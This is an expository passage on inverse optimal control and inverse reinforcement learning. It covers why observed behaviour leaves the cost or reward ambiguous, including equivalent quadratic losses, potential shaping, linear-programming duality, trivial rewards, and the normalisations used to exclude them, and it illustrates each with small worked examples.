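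Kreindler and Hedrick studied the problem with one control in *On the Equivalence of Quadratic Loss Functions* (1970). According to Casti (1976), in *Invariant Theory, the Riccati Group, and Linear Control Problems*, they showed that exactly n parameters are needed to describe it, and that these can be the diagonal entries of Q. A vehicle whose driver controls the rate of change of the acceleration shows why the off-diagonal entries are unnecessary. Its state is position x₁, speed x₂ and acceleration x₃. The products x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ are half the rates of change of x₁² and x₂², so their weights do not affect the optimal behaviour. The product x₁x₃ is the rate of change of x₁x₂, minus x₂², so a weight on position times acceleration acts like a negative weight on squared speed.

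Some of the negative weights that researchers have found in fits to human data may come from the form of cost they assumed. The state cost (x₁ + x₃)² is never negative, and together with u² it defines a proper regulator. Rewriting it without the cross weight gives x₁² − 2x₂² + x₃², which appears to reward speed. A researcher who fits only diagonal weights to this driver would therefore find a negative weight on squared speed, even though a cost that is never negative explains the driving.

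### From equivalent losses to the Riccati group

Suga (1967), in *Some Inverse Problems in Optimal Control*, had already found this ambiguity in linear systems with several controls. A given linear control law does not fully determine the loss function, because some performance indices do not depend on the input. Suga called this the "uncontrollability of performance index". The integral of 2x₁x₂ for the vehicle is one such index, because the driver cannot change it once the start and end are fixed.

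Willems (1971), in *Least Squares Stationary Optimal Control and the Algebraic Riccati Equation*, called such quantities path-independent integrals. A term does not affect the optimal behaviour if its integral depends only on the endpoints of the path, or equivalently, if the integral is zero around every path that returns to its starting point. For a quadratic term and a plant whose controls can reach every state, it is enough to check sinusoidal paths. The product of position and speed passes this check, but squared speed fails because it is positive almost everywhere on the path.

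Neither the quadratic cost nor the linear plant is essential. Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, started from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation. Let V(x) be the lowest total cost from state x onwards. When time does not enter explicitly, the equation requires that running cost plus dV/dt be zero under the observed control and no less than zero under any other. Call this sum D(x, u). Then

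running cost = D(x, u) − dV/dt,

and the costs that explain the behaviour are those one obtains by choosing a V and a D that is zero for the observed control and never negative. The quadratic identity above is the special case with V = xᵀPx and D = (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx).

Casti derived from this a linear partial differential equation that every such cost must satisfy. He conceded that it is of little practical use until one assumes a form for the cost, and then worked through the regulator with R equal to the identity. The observed gain gives the equation K = BᵀL, where L is the unknown matrix that P denotes elsewhere, and this equation usually has many solutions. Each L gives its own state weights,

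Q = KᵀK − LA − AᵀL.

For the double integrator, K = BᵀL fixes three of the four entries of the symmetric matrix L and leaves the top left entry ℓ free. The formula then gives diagonal weights of 1 and a cross weight of 1.73 − ℓ. Casti concluded that Q is unique only when B is square and invertible, which agrees with the count above. An errata sheet to the memorandum adds that L must be positive definite and that only solutions with a positive semidefinite Q are of interest. These conditions narrow the choice of Q but do not make it unique.

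*On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two integral criteria to lead to the same feedback law on a fixed plant, and recovers the earlier quadratic results as a special case. The ambiguity is much larger outside the quadratic family. On the double integrator, the rate of change of any smooth function φ of position can be added to the cost without changing the optimal control. For a vehicle that must end at rest at zero, adding 4x₁³x₂, the rate of change of x₁⁴, leaves the optimal control at −x₁ − 1.73x₂. Restricting the cost to quadratics therefore excludes infinitely many alternatives that fit the observed driving equally well.

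The 1976 memorandum puts the quadratic case into the language of transformation groups. Casti allowed a cross term 2xᵀSu in the running cost and a charge xᵀP₀x on the final state, so that the matrices A, B, Q, R, S and P₀ describe a problem completely. He then listed four operations on them, which he called the Riccati group:

- a change of coordinates for the state;
- a change of coordinates for the control;
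- the application of an arbitrary feedback law, after which the control measures the departure from that law;
- the addition of a constant symmetric matrix M to P.

Only adding M leaves the plant, the control and the gain unchanged. It replaces Q by Q − AᵀM − MA, S by S − MB and P₀ by P₀ + M. This subtracts the rate of change of xᵀMx from the running cost and adds xᵀMx to the terminal cost. With a cross term, the gain is R⁻¹(BᵀP + Sᵀ). It stays the same because P becomes P + M, which adds BᵀM to BᵀP, and the change in S subtracts BᵀM from Sᵀ.

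Casti wanted to make the Riccati equation easier to solve, not to infer what an agent wants, so he looked for the simplest problem in each equivalence class. When P₀ already solves the algebraic Riccati equation, the four operations can remove every part of the cost except the control penalty. The control then represents deviation from the optimal control law, so the remaining cost is again the copying objective.

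### Potential shaping

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same operation while trying to speed up training. Agents learn slowly when rewards are rare, so engineers add extra rewards as hints, and a careless hint changes what the agent learns to do. Suppose the agent of the earlier examples receives a reward of 1 for each step that it begins in the kitchen and nothing in the hall, with a discount factor of 0.9. It should go to the kitchen and stay there. Now suppose an engineer adds a bonus of 2 for entering the kitchen, meaning only to speed up the first crossing. Starting from the kitchen, walking out and back in repeatedly is then worth about 14.7, while staying is worth 10.

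Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which hints are safe. Their answer, potential shaping, starts from any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the sum of discounted shaping rewards along a path, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(initial state) remains. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that terminal states must also have zero potential in finite-length episodes. The safe version of the kitchen bonus has a potential of 2.22 in the kitchen and zero in the hall. It still gives 2 for entering, but subtracts 2.22 for leaving and 0.22 for each step the agent stays.

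The table gives the reward for each move under two other potentials. Under the original reward, the agent can earn 9 from the hall and 10 from the kitchen.

| Move | Original reward | Potential of 5 in the hall, 0 in the kitchen | Potential of 9 in the hall, 10 in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, cross to kitchen | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Hall, stay | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Kitchen, stay | 1 | 1 | 0 |
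| Kitchen, cross to hall | 1 | 5.5 | −0.9 |

In the middle column, the agent's best policy is still to enter the kitchen and stay, although reading the shaped rewards as likes and dislikes would suggest that it hates entering and loves leaving. The 5.5 it gets for leaving does not make up for the 5 it loses by returning and the reward it misses in the meantime. In the last column, the potential equals the agent's best value in each room, and the reward is zero for the observed actions and negative for all others. This is the copying reward again, and machine learning researchers call these numbers advantages.

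In all three columns, the best action in each room is worth 0.9 more than the other if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Shaping doesn't change these differences, so an observer cannot tell the columns apart even by watching a noisy agent whose errors reveal the size of the differences. In the formula that Cao and colleagues found for such agents, quoted in the previous section, the observed behaviour determines the term λ log π(a|s), and the terms v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) are the expected shaping reward for the potential Φ = −v.

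Casti's addition of M and potential shaping match term by term once one writes the regulator's cost as a negative reward.

| | Adding M to P | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the state | xᵀMx | Φ(s) |
| Added to the running reward | xᵀ(AᵀM + MA)x + 2xᵀMBu | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Condition at the end | P₀ becomes P₀ + M | Φ is zero in terminal states |
| Best total from a state | Cost xᵀPx becomes xᵀ(P + M)x | Value V\*(s) becomes V\*(s) − Φ(s) |
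| What stays the same | The gain K | The set of optimal policies |

The discount factor accounts for one difference. The shaping term equals γ(Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) − (1 − γ)Φ(s), which is the discounted change in the potential minus a fraction of its current value. A constant potential has no effect in the undiscounted regulator, but in a discounted MDP it changes every reward by the same amount. With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of 10 everywhere subtracts 1 from every step. A discounted regulator works in the same way. If costs are discounted at a rate ρ, adding 2x₁x₂ alone to the cost changes how the vehicle should move, while adding 2x₁x₂ − ρx₁² does not. Which objectives an observer cannot tell apart therefore depends on how the agent discounts the future, which the observer must know or assume.

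The 1999 result also includes a converse. According to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), shaping is the only class of transformations that preserves the best policy when one has no prior knowledge of the dynamics. The theorem concerns a fixed term added to an arbitrary reward, so it does not cover multiplying the reward by a positive constant, which also preserves the best policy. It also does not rule out other ambiguities in a particular environment. The observer in an inverse problem usually knows the environment, and the set of rewards he cannot tell apart is then larger.

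### Shaping as a property of linear programmes

An MDP is also a linear programme, and in that form the ambiguity is one that operations researchers will recognise. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, so that a visit at time t counts γᵗ. The agent's total reward is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in these quantities. They must satisfy one flow constraint for each state s′,

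Σₐ μ(s′, a) = μ₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) μ(s, a),

where μ₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. The constraint requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals.

In any linear programme, one can add a multiple of an equality constraint to the objective without changing which plan is best. If a firm must ship exactly ten units over two routes, adding 1 to the unit cost of both routes adds 10 to the cost of every plan. Multiply the flow constraint of each state s′ by Φ(s′), and add the multiples to the total reward. The reward for taking a in s then changes by

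γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

which is potential shaping, and the total changes by −Σ μ₀(s′)Φ(s′) for every policy.

An agent that starts in the hall, crosses to the kitchen and then stays there has μ = 1 for crossing from the hall and μ = 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for staying in the kitchen. It earns 9 under the original reward and 4 under the reward in the middle column, which is 5 less. An agent that paces between the rooms forever has μ = 5.26 for crossing from the hall and μ = 4.74 for crossing from the kitchen. It earns 4.74 under the original reward and −0.26 under the other, which is also exactly 5 less.

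The values V\*(s) are the dual variables of the flow constraints. Subtracting their contribution from the rewards leaves the advantages in the last column, which are zero for actions the agent uses and at most zero for the others. These are the complementary slackness conditions of the first section, with the signs reversed because the objective is a reward. The matrix P plays the same role in the regulator, where xᵀPx is the value of state x.

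This view also shows how much ambiguity remains apart from shaping. In the two rooms, the reward has four entries and there are two flow constraints, so removing the effect of shaping leaves only the two differences of 0.9. An exactly optimal agent would behave the same way if these differences were any other positive numbers.

### What the correspondence leaves out

The ambiguity of scale, which setting R = 1 removes in a regulator with one control, is not a case of shaping. With several controls, the observer faces a further ambiguity. Let each of two controls move its own coordinate, so that dx₁/dt = u₁ and dx₂/dt = u₂, and suppose the controller uses u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. This law is optimal for the cost

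x₁² + u₁² + c(x₂² + u₂²)

for every positive c. With c = 100, errors in the second coordinate matter a hundred times as much as errors in the first, and the law contains no trace of it, because neither control affects the other coordinate. Here B is square and invertible, so this is the very case in which Casti found a unique Q. His uniqueness depends on having set R to the identity, which amounts to assuming that c = 1.

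When we observe people, c is often the most important number. Someone may look after two separate projects equally well but care far more about one of them, and their behaviour will show this only when the projects compete for their time.

Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour when they depend on where the agent lands as well as on what it does. Suppose the kitchen door sticks, so the agent gets through on only half its attempts. A reward of 10 for getting through and −10 for failing has the same average as a reward of zero either way, so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves the same under both. An observer who inferred the 10 and −10 rewards would believe that the agent cares a great deal about getting through. This ambiguity does not arise in the deterministic regulator, because the state and control determine the next state.

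### A classification of reward ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect these freedoms into one scheme. They treat each source of data as a function of the reward. Two rewards that produce the same data belong to the same class, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. They describe each class by the transformations that turn one reward in it into another.

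One of these transformations moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average, as with the sticking door. They call it S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state, and it also allows any change to the reward for transitions that cannot happen. The widest class consists of the optimality-preserving transformations. A reward R₂ belongs to it if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

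E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

where the average is over the next state S′ and equality holds exactly for the actions that were optimal under the original reward. Ψ is the new value function. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman condition from Casti's analysis with discounting, random transitions and the signs of a reward. The gap between the two sides corresponds to D, the charge for departing from the observed behaviour. Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling are all special cases.

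| What the observer knows completely | What it leaves undetermined in the reward |
|---|---|
| The value of every action in every state | S′-redistribution |
| The policy of a noisy agent with a known noise level | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| The paths such an agent takes | The same, and any reward on transitions it can never reach |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
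| The paths of an agent that uses all its optimal actions | The same, with fewer restrictions in states it does not visit |

The rows for noisy agents cover two standard models. One is the softmax rule, which Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational and apply to the advantages, and the other is the bonus for randomness that Cao and colleagues used. Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is identical for both. Scaling is missing from these rows only because the observer knows the noise level. An observer who doesn't know it cannot distinguish an agent with large rewards and low precision from one with small rewards and high precision, because doubling every reward and halving the precision leaves the choices unchanged.

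The last row allows more than it may seem to. Suppose the kitchen also has a door to a garden that the agent never enters. The garden could be unpleasant, but it could also be wonderful if the reward for going through the door is low enough to offset its value. Skalse and colleagues say that the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to "compensate" for the value of what lies beyond them. The agent's path constrains only the combination of the reward for going through the door and the value of the garden.

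Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. Skalse and colleagues call it harmless when every reward that fits the data gives the same answer in the application. It is harmless for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, since all the transformations in the table preserve optimal actions at least in the states that the agent visits. But almost all of them can change a conclusion about how much the agent values the kitchen. The theorems assume unlimited data and an agent that behaves exactly as the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. With a finite record of a real person, the set of rewards that the observer cannot rule out will be larger than the table allows, and if the model is wrong, that set may not contain the true reward.

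## Objectives that make everything optimal, and how they are excluded

Shaping changes a reward but preserves the optimal behaviour, whereas a reward of zero makes every policy optimal because all policies earn the same total. Zero therefore explains any behaviour, and an algorithm that stops at the first objective that fits may return it. Researchers call such objectives trivial solutions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue. Researchers in operations research and machine learning have since found several ways to exclude trivial solutions, each of which adds an assumption about the agent. Judging these methods requires the full set of objectives that fit the behaviour, which follows from linear programming duality.

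### The costs that fit an observed plan

Take the linear programme of the first section, and treat the limits on each quantity as requirements like any other. The planner then minimises Σ cⱼxⱼ subject to a list of inequalities aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ, where aᵢ is the list of coefficients in requirement i. A requirement is binding if the observed plan x⁰ meets it with nothing to spare. The plan is optimal for the cost c exactly when

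c = Σ πᵢaᵢ, with every πᵢ ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the binding requirements only.

If c is such a combination, any other allowed plan x costs Σ πᵢ(aᵢ·x − aᵢ·x⁰) more than x⁰. This difference cannot be negative, because each aᵢ·x is at least bᵢ and each aᵢ·x⁰ equals bᵢ for a binding requirement. Conversely, if c is not such a combination, Farkas's lemma guarantees that the planner can lower the cost by changing x⁰ slightly in some direction that breaks no requirement. Ahuja and Orlin derive the same set from complementary slackness, with separate prices for the upper and lower limits.

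For the firm that sends all ten units by route 1, two requirements are binding. The requirement to ship at least ten units has coefficients (1, 1), and the requirement that route 2 carry at least zero units has coefficients (0, 1). Their non-negative combinations are the pairs (π, π + λ), so route 2 costs at least as much as route 1, as before. A plan with no binding requirements is optimal only if every cost is zero, because there are no coefficients to combine.

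The set of costs that make a plan optimal always contains zero, because all the prices can be zero. If the contract is for exactly ten units, the set also contains every positive and negative multiple of (1, 1), because an equality is equivalent to two opposite inequalities that always bind, so its price can have either sign. For example, if both routes cost 1 per unit, every allowed plan costs ten. In general, a cost is trivial when its total is the same for every allowed plan, as it is for any linear combination of the equality constraints' coefficients.

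### The rewards that fit an observed policy

The linear programme for a Markov decision process, given in the previous section, has one equality constraint per state, the flow constraint, so it has many trivial rewards. Suppose the agent always takes the same action in a given state and visits every state. The binding constraints are then the flow constraints and the lower limit of zero on each action the agent never takes. Combining them, with the signs reversed because the agent maximises, gives

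r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′) − δ(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state, and δ(s, a) is zero for the observed actions and non-negative for the others. The V terms are potential shaping with potential −V, and −δ(s, a) is the advantage from the previous section. A reward therefore fits a policy if and only if it is a shaping term minus a non-negative penalty on unused actions.

The trivial rewards are those with no charge. In the hall and kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose V is 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. The formula gives a reward of −9 for crossing to the kitchen, 0 for staying in the hall, 1 for staying in the kitchen and 10 for leaving it. These rewards look like strong preferences, but every policy earns a discounted total of 0 starting from the hall and 10 starting from the kitchen. A programme that excludes only the zero reward would still allow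 this one.

The agent's behaviour implies only that both charges are at least zero, and errors can remove even that information, as the clerk's error did for the firm's two routes. If the record also contains one occasion when the agent stayed in the hall and one when it left the kitchen, an observer who requires exact optimality must set both charges to zero, which leaves only trivial rewards.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

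Ng and Russell first considered a reward R(s) that depends on the state and not on the action. Label the actions so that a₁ is the observed action in each state, and let P₁ and Pₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities under a₁ and under another action a. For the observed action the formula above reads R = V − γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Any other action must produce the same R, which makes its charge γ(P₁ − Pₐ)V. Since charges cannot be negative,

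(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

This is Ng and Russell's condition, and it is the inverse linear programme of operations research applied to a Markov decision process. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive it directly from the Bellman equation. The reward in a state is the same for every action, so the best action is the one whose next states have the highest value on average, which means P₁V ≥ PₐV.

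In the two rooms, a₁ takes the agent from the hall to the kitchen or keeps it in the kitchen if it is already there. The condition for each room is R(kitchen) − R(hall) ≥ 0. The only trivial rewards that satisfy it are constant, giving both rooms the same number. A constant reward satisfies the condition in any Markov decision process, because the rows of P₁ and Pₐ each sum to one and the constant cancels in the difference.

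Papers sometimes overlook constant rewards. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition geometrically. Each unused action in each state gives a vector, and a reward fits if its inner product with each of these vectors is at least zero. They sort problems into three regimes, one of which is for problems where only the zero reward fits. No problem falls in that regime, because a constant reward always fits. In some problems, though, only constant rewards fit. If an agent stays in whichever room it starts in, a fitting reward must satisfy R(hall) ≥ R(kitchen) and R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall), so the observer must conclude that the agent doesn't care where it is.

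### Staying close to an earlier estimate

Ahuja and Orlin look for the cost vector nearest to an earlier estimate, which is another way to avoid trivial solutions. For the shortest route through a network, they show that this takes no more work than solving the original problem. The analyst computes the shortest distances under the estimated costs, then lowers the cost of each road on the observed route by whatever it adds beyond the shortest distance. If the estimate is 50 for the coast road and 40 for the motorway, and the driver takes the coast road, the method lowers the coast road to 40. The two roads then have equal costs, even if the driver prefers the coast road.

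The same thing happens whenever the estimate conflicts with the behaviour. The corrected estimate is the nearest point to the original in the convex set of objectives that make the observed plan optimal. It therefore lies on the set's boundary, where at least one other plan ties with the observed one. The analyst learns that the estimate was wrong but moves it only as far as the tie.

Suppose the observer in the two-room example expects the agent to like the hall and estimates a reward of 1 there and 0 in the kitchen. The agent then goes to the kitchen and stays. The nearest fitting reward, measured by the largest change, is 0.5 in both rooms, a trivial solution under which all policies tie. A trivial solution is harder to spot if the reward may also depend on the action. If the initial estimate is 1 for either action in the hall and 0 for either in the kitchen, the nearest fitting reward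 is 1.45 for crossing to the kitchen, 0.55 for staying in the hall, 0.45 for staying in the kitchen and −0.45 for leaving it. These four rewards all differ, but every policy earns 5.5 starting in the hall and 4.5 starting in the kitchen.

If the estimate already fits the behaviour, the method returns it unchanged, and if the estimate is zero, it returns zero. The method therefore excludes trivial solutions only when the estimate is good. That is reasonable for a geologist who knows roughly how fast waves travel through rock, but when the method is applied to people, the answer is mostly the observer's own guess about what those people want. The method is still in use, and *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* reports closeness to a nominal cost vector as one measure of its method's performance.

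### Fixing the size of the objective

Another way to exclude zero is to fix the size of the cost vector, for instance by requiring its length to be 1. But the vectors of length 1 form the surface of a ball, which is not convex. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length about 0.71. Linear programming works only with convex sets, so it cannot handle this requirement directly.

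Some measures of size avoid this difficulty. If the size of a cost vector with n entries is its largest absolute entry, the surface consists of 2n flat faces, and the analyst can solve a linear programme on each and keep the best result. If the size is the sum of absolute entries, there are 2ⁿ faces, which is more than a billion when n = 30. But if the analyst knows that no cost is negative, only one of those faces matters, and the requirement becomes a single linear equation, Σ cⱼ = 1.

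In *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd estimate an objective from choices that are optimal or nearly optimal at several values of a known parameter, together with prior knowledge or assumptions about the objective. Some assumption is needed however many choices are observed, because the zero objective makes all of them optimal. One application they list is inferring consumers' utility functions from purchases, where a sign restriction is a natural assumption if shoppers never mind having more of a good.

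Fixing the size of the reward excludes zero but not the other trivial solutions. In the two-room example, with the hall's reward written first, the non-negative rewards that sum to 1 and fit the behaviour range from (0.5, 0.5), which is constant, to (0, 1). The sum constraint also excludes some rewards that fit. An agent that dislikes the hall as much as it likes the kitchen has the reward (−1, 1), which sums to zero, so no rescaling will make it sum to 1. To exclude the constants as well, the observer has to fix the level, for example by setting the hall's reward to zero.

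Control theorists mostly avoided this difficulty by convention. They set R = 1 in the regulator, which penalizes control effort through the term u². Neither the zero cost nor a pure rate of change contains that term, so the normalization excludes every trivial solution, but it assumes from the start that the agent minds effort.

### Margins and bounds on the reward

Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, presents their programme to students as a series of repairs. The fit conditions alone admit R = 0, so one maximises the difference between the observed actions and the others. That difference grows without limit as the reward grows, so one bounds the reward. One may also want a simple reward, so one subtracts a penalty. In the form that Komanduru and Honorio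 give, the programme is to maximise

Σ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over the states, subject to the fit conditions and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The minimum picks out the closest competitor among the unused actions in each state. Parr's slides add up the differences over all unused actions instead, which comes to the same thing when there are only two actions.

In the two rooms each state contributes R(kitchen) − R(hall), so the objective is 2[R(kitchen) − R(hall)] − λ(|R(hall)| + |R(kitchen)|). With R_max = 1 and λ below 2, the solution is −1 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen, so the size of the reward is just the bound that the analyst chose. With λ above 2, the solution is zero in both rooms, so the penalty that was meant to simplify the reward brings back the trivial solution.

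Adding a third room, a pantry beyond the kitchen, shows how the penalty works when there is more to choose between. At each step the agent can move one room towards the pantry or one room towards the hall, and a move outwards at either end leaves it where it is. It always moves towards the pantry and stays there. The solutions for R_max = 1 are as follows.

| Penalty λ | Hall | Kitchen | Pantry |
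|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent whose real rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 behaves this way. If someone locks the pantry, it will settle in the kitchen. With the pantry locked, the rewards inferred in the first and third rows make the agent indifferent between hall and kitchen, and only those in the narrow second band predict its choice correctly. The observed behaviour does not determine which λ to use. The preference for sparse rewards is also an assumption about the agent, since it favours explanations in which the agent cares about one thing over those in which it cares about several to different degrees.

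Komanduru and Honorio propose dropping both the bound and λ. They require each difference (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R to be at least 1 and look for the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values. This excludes trivial rewards, which make every difference zero. In the two rooms, the requirement becomes R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall) + 1, and the smallest possible sum is 1. The programme still doesn't choose a single reward, because many achieve this minimum, including (0, 1), in which the kitchen is good, (−1, 0), in which the hall is bad, and everything between them.

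In return, requiring a margin gives a guarantee when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. If some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 satisfies every condition with a margin of β, and the error in the estimated conditions is at most β/2, then the reward computed from the estimates still makes the observed policy optimal under the true probabilities. This leads to a bound on the number of samples needed. For the two rooms β is 1, and if the agent can reach every room from the start in one step with probability at least one half, the bound is about 27 million samples for 95% confidence. Learning the layout of two rooms takes far fewer, so the bound is useful mainly for how it scales. It grows like 1/β², so it is infinite when β is zero, as it is when the observed policy can only tie for best.

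Requiring a margin also means assuming that the agent's preferences are strong enough to separate its choice from the others, and the problem then has no solution for the agent that stays put in either room.

### Margins between whole policies

In IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, one option is to maximise the gap between the expert's policy and the second-best policy, where the earlier programme compared single actions. Abbeel and Ng had built their apprenticeship algorithm on comparisons of this sort. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s), so the value of a policy is w·μ, where μ is the policy's discounted total of each feature. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

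- find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin;
- stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance;
- otherwise compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

Limiting the length of the weight vector to at most 1 removes the nonconvexity, because the vectors within that limit form a solid ball, which is convex. The problem becomes a quadratic programme that standard solvers can handle. The ball includes zero, but zero is never optimal as long as some weights give the expert a positive margin, because scaling those weights up to length 1 increases the margin.

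Let the features be "in the hall" and "in the kitchen", and let the agent start in the hall. The expert's totals are 1 and 9. If the first policy on the list is to stay in the hall forever, its totals are 10 and 0, and the best separating weights are −0.71 for the hall and 0.71 for the kitchen, with a margin of 12.7. The best policy for these weights is the expert's, which is to cross to the kitchen and stay there. In the next round the largest margin is zero, so the algorithm stops. Zero weights also achieve this margin.

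The trivial solution thus reappears when the algorithm succeeds. A simpler version, which Abbeel and Ng call the projection method, shows this more clearly. It sets the weights equal to the difference between the expert's totals and the closest totals reached so far. In the example, the weights are (−9, 9) in the first round and (0, 0) in the second. Their size measures how far the learner still is from the expert, not how much the expert likes kitchens.

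None of this matters for apprenticeship, because Abbeel and Ng need only a policy whose totals are close to the expert's. If the totals differ by at most ε, the two policies differ by at most ε in value under any weights of length at most 1, and the true weights are assumed to be among these. Parr describes the method as constraint generation, because there are exponentially many rival policies and the algorithm adds them one at a time. Constraint generation is not generally guaranteed to finish early, but Abbeel and Ng prove that here the number of rounds grows roughly as k log k in the number of features k and does not depend on the number of states.

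Requiring the expert to beat every rival by the same margin can be a bad idea, because a rival may differ from the expert only slightly. A rival might copy the expert for fifty steps, leave the kitchen once, return, and copy the expert again. Because of discounting, that one departure barely changes the rival's total reward, so the kitchen's reward would have to exceed the hall's by more than 200 to give the expert a lead of 1. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) avoid this with maximum margin planning, in which the required lead depends on how different the rival's behaviour is. According to slides from the University of Toronto, the method uses a margin over the best rival policy plus a measure of similarity, and it suffers when the expert is not optimal.

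Suppose the required lead is the discounted number of steps on which the rival acts differently from the expert. In the two rooms, each such step lowers the rival's return, counted from that step, by 0.9 times the difference between the rewards. The condition is therefore the same for all rivals, including the one that leaves the kitchen once: R(kitchen) − R(hall) ≥ 1.11. The shortest weights that satisfy it are −0.56 for the hall and 0.56 for the kitchen. In any Markov decision process where the expert visits every state, requiring this lead amounts to requiring that each action the expert doesn't use lower the return, counted from the step where it is taken, by at least 1.

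### The problem as a current textbook programme

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, surveys thirty applications, from memory management in language models to recommendation lists, and sorts them by type of mathematical programme. Inverse reinforcement learning is the only entry under inverse optimization. Dong writes it with feature weights θ, the values V of the expert's policy, and slacks ξ that measure by how much a condition fails:

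minimise ½‖θ‖² + C Σ ξ(s, a),

subject to V(s) = r(s, a₁) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a₁)V(s′) for the expert's action a₁ in each state, and

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′) + 1 − ξ(s, a) for every other action, with ξ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and C sets how heavily violations of the conditions are penalised. Without the 1 and the slacks, the conditions are the duality conditions for a policy to be optimal. The 1 is the margin, ‖θ‖² replaces Ng and Russell's bound and penalty, and the slacks allow for an expert who is not quite optimal. The programme is convex, so solvers can find its best solution when the number of states is moderate and the dynamics are known.

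With one weight per room, the familiar agent's weights are −0.56 for the hall and 0.56 for the kitchen, provided C is at least 0.31. When C is smaller, violating the conditions adds less to the objective than keeping the weights that large, so the weights shrink towards zero. At C = 0.1 they are −0.18 and 0.18.

Penalising the squared size of a reward also removes any trivial component from it, which the earlier devices mostly fail to do. Any fitting reward is a shaping term plus something else, and shaping leaves the margins unchanged, so the smallest reward contains no shaping term. With a separate weight for each action in each room, and C large enough, the programme returns −0.52 for staying in the hall, 0.52 for staying in the kitchen, 0.03 for crossing to the kitchen and −0.03 for crossing back. Adding a multiple of a trivial reward would not make this reward smaller. However, its being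 the smallest is no evidence that it is the agent's reward.

The next table lists the rewards each device returns for the agent that goes to the kitchen and stays there, when the reward depends only on the room.

| Device | Hall | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Orlin, estimate (1, 0), smallest largest change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ahuja and Orlin, estimate (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Non-negative rewards that sum to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
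| Ng and Russell, R_max = 1, λ below 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Ng and Russell, λ above 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Komanduru and Honorio | −1 to 0 | One more than the hall |
| Abbeel and Ng, first round | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ratliff and colleagues, lead equal to the number of differing steps | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| Dong, C at least 0.31 | −0.56 | 0.56 |

In every non-trivial row, the kitchen is better than the hall, which is all the behaviour showed. The sizes of the numbers come from a bound, a length or a margin that the analyst set to 1, so they are not comparable between two people, or between two things one person cares about when the inferences come from separate records.

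A trivial answer is sometimes useful. For the agent that stays put in either room, Dong's programme with one weight per room returns zero for every value of C, a sign that the assumed family of rewards cannot explain the behaviour. The two conditions conflict, and no difference between the rooms' weights lowers the total slack. A rule that forbids zero would have hidden this problem by returning a constant reward of the required size. When the reward may also depend on the action, and C is at least 0.5, the same programme returns 0.5 for staying and −0.5 for crossing in both rooms, which sensibly describes an agent that dislikes moving.

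## Choosing one objective from an equivalent set

Many objectives still fit the behaviour after the trivial ones are excluded, so an observer who wants a single answer has to choose one by convention. Economists face the same choice, and Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, distinguishes a convention from an assumption. A normalization picks exactly one member from each class of equivalent objectives. The data can determine a quantity only if it has the same value for every member of the class; otherwise, any single answer comes from the normalization.

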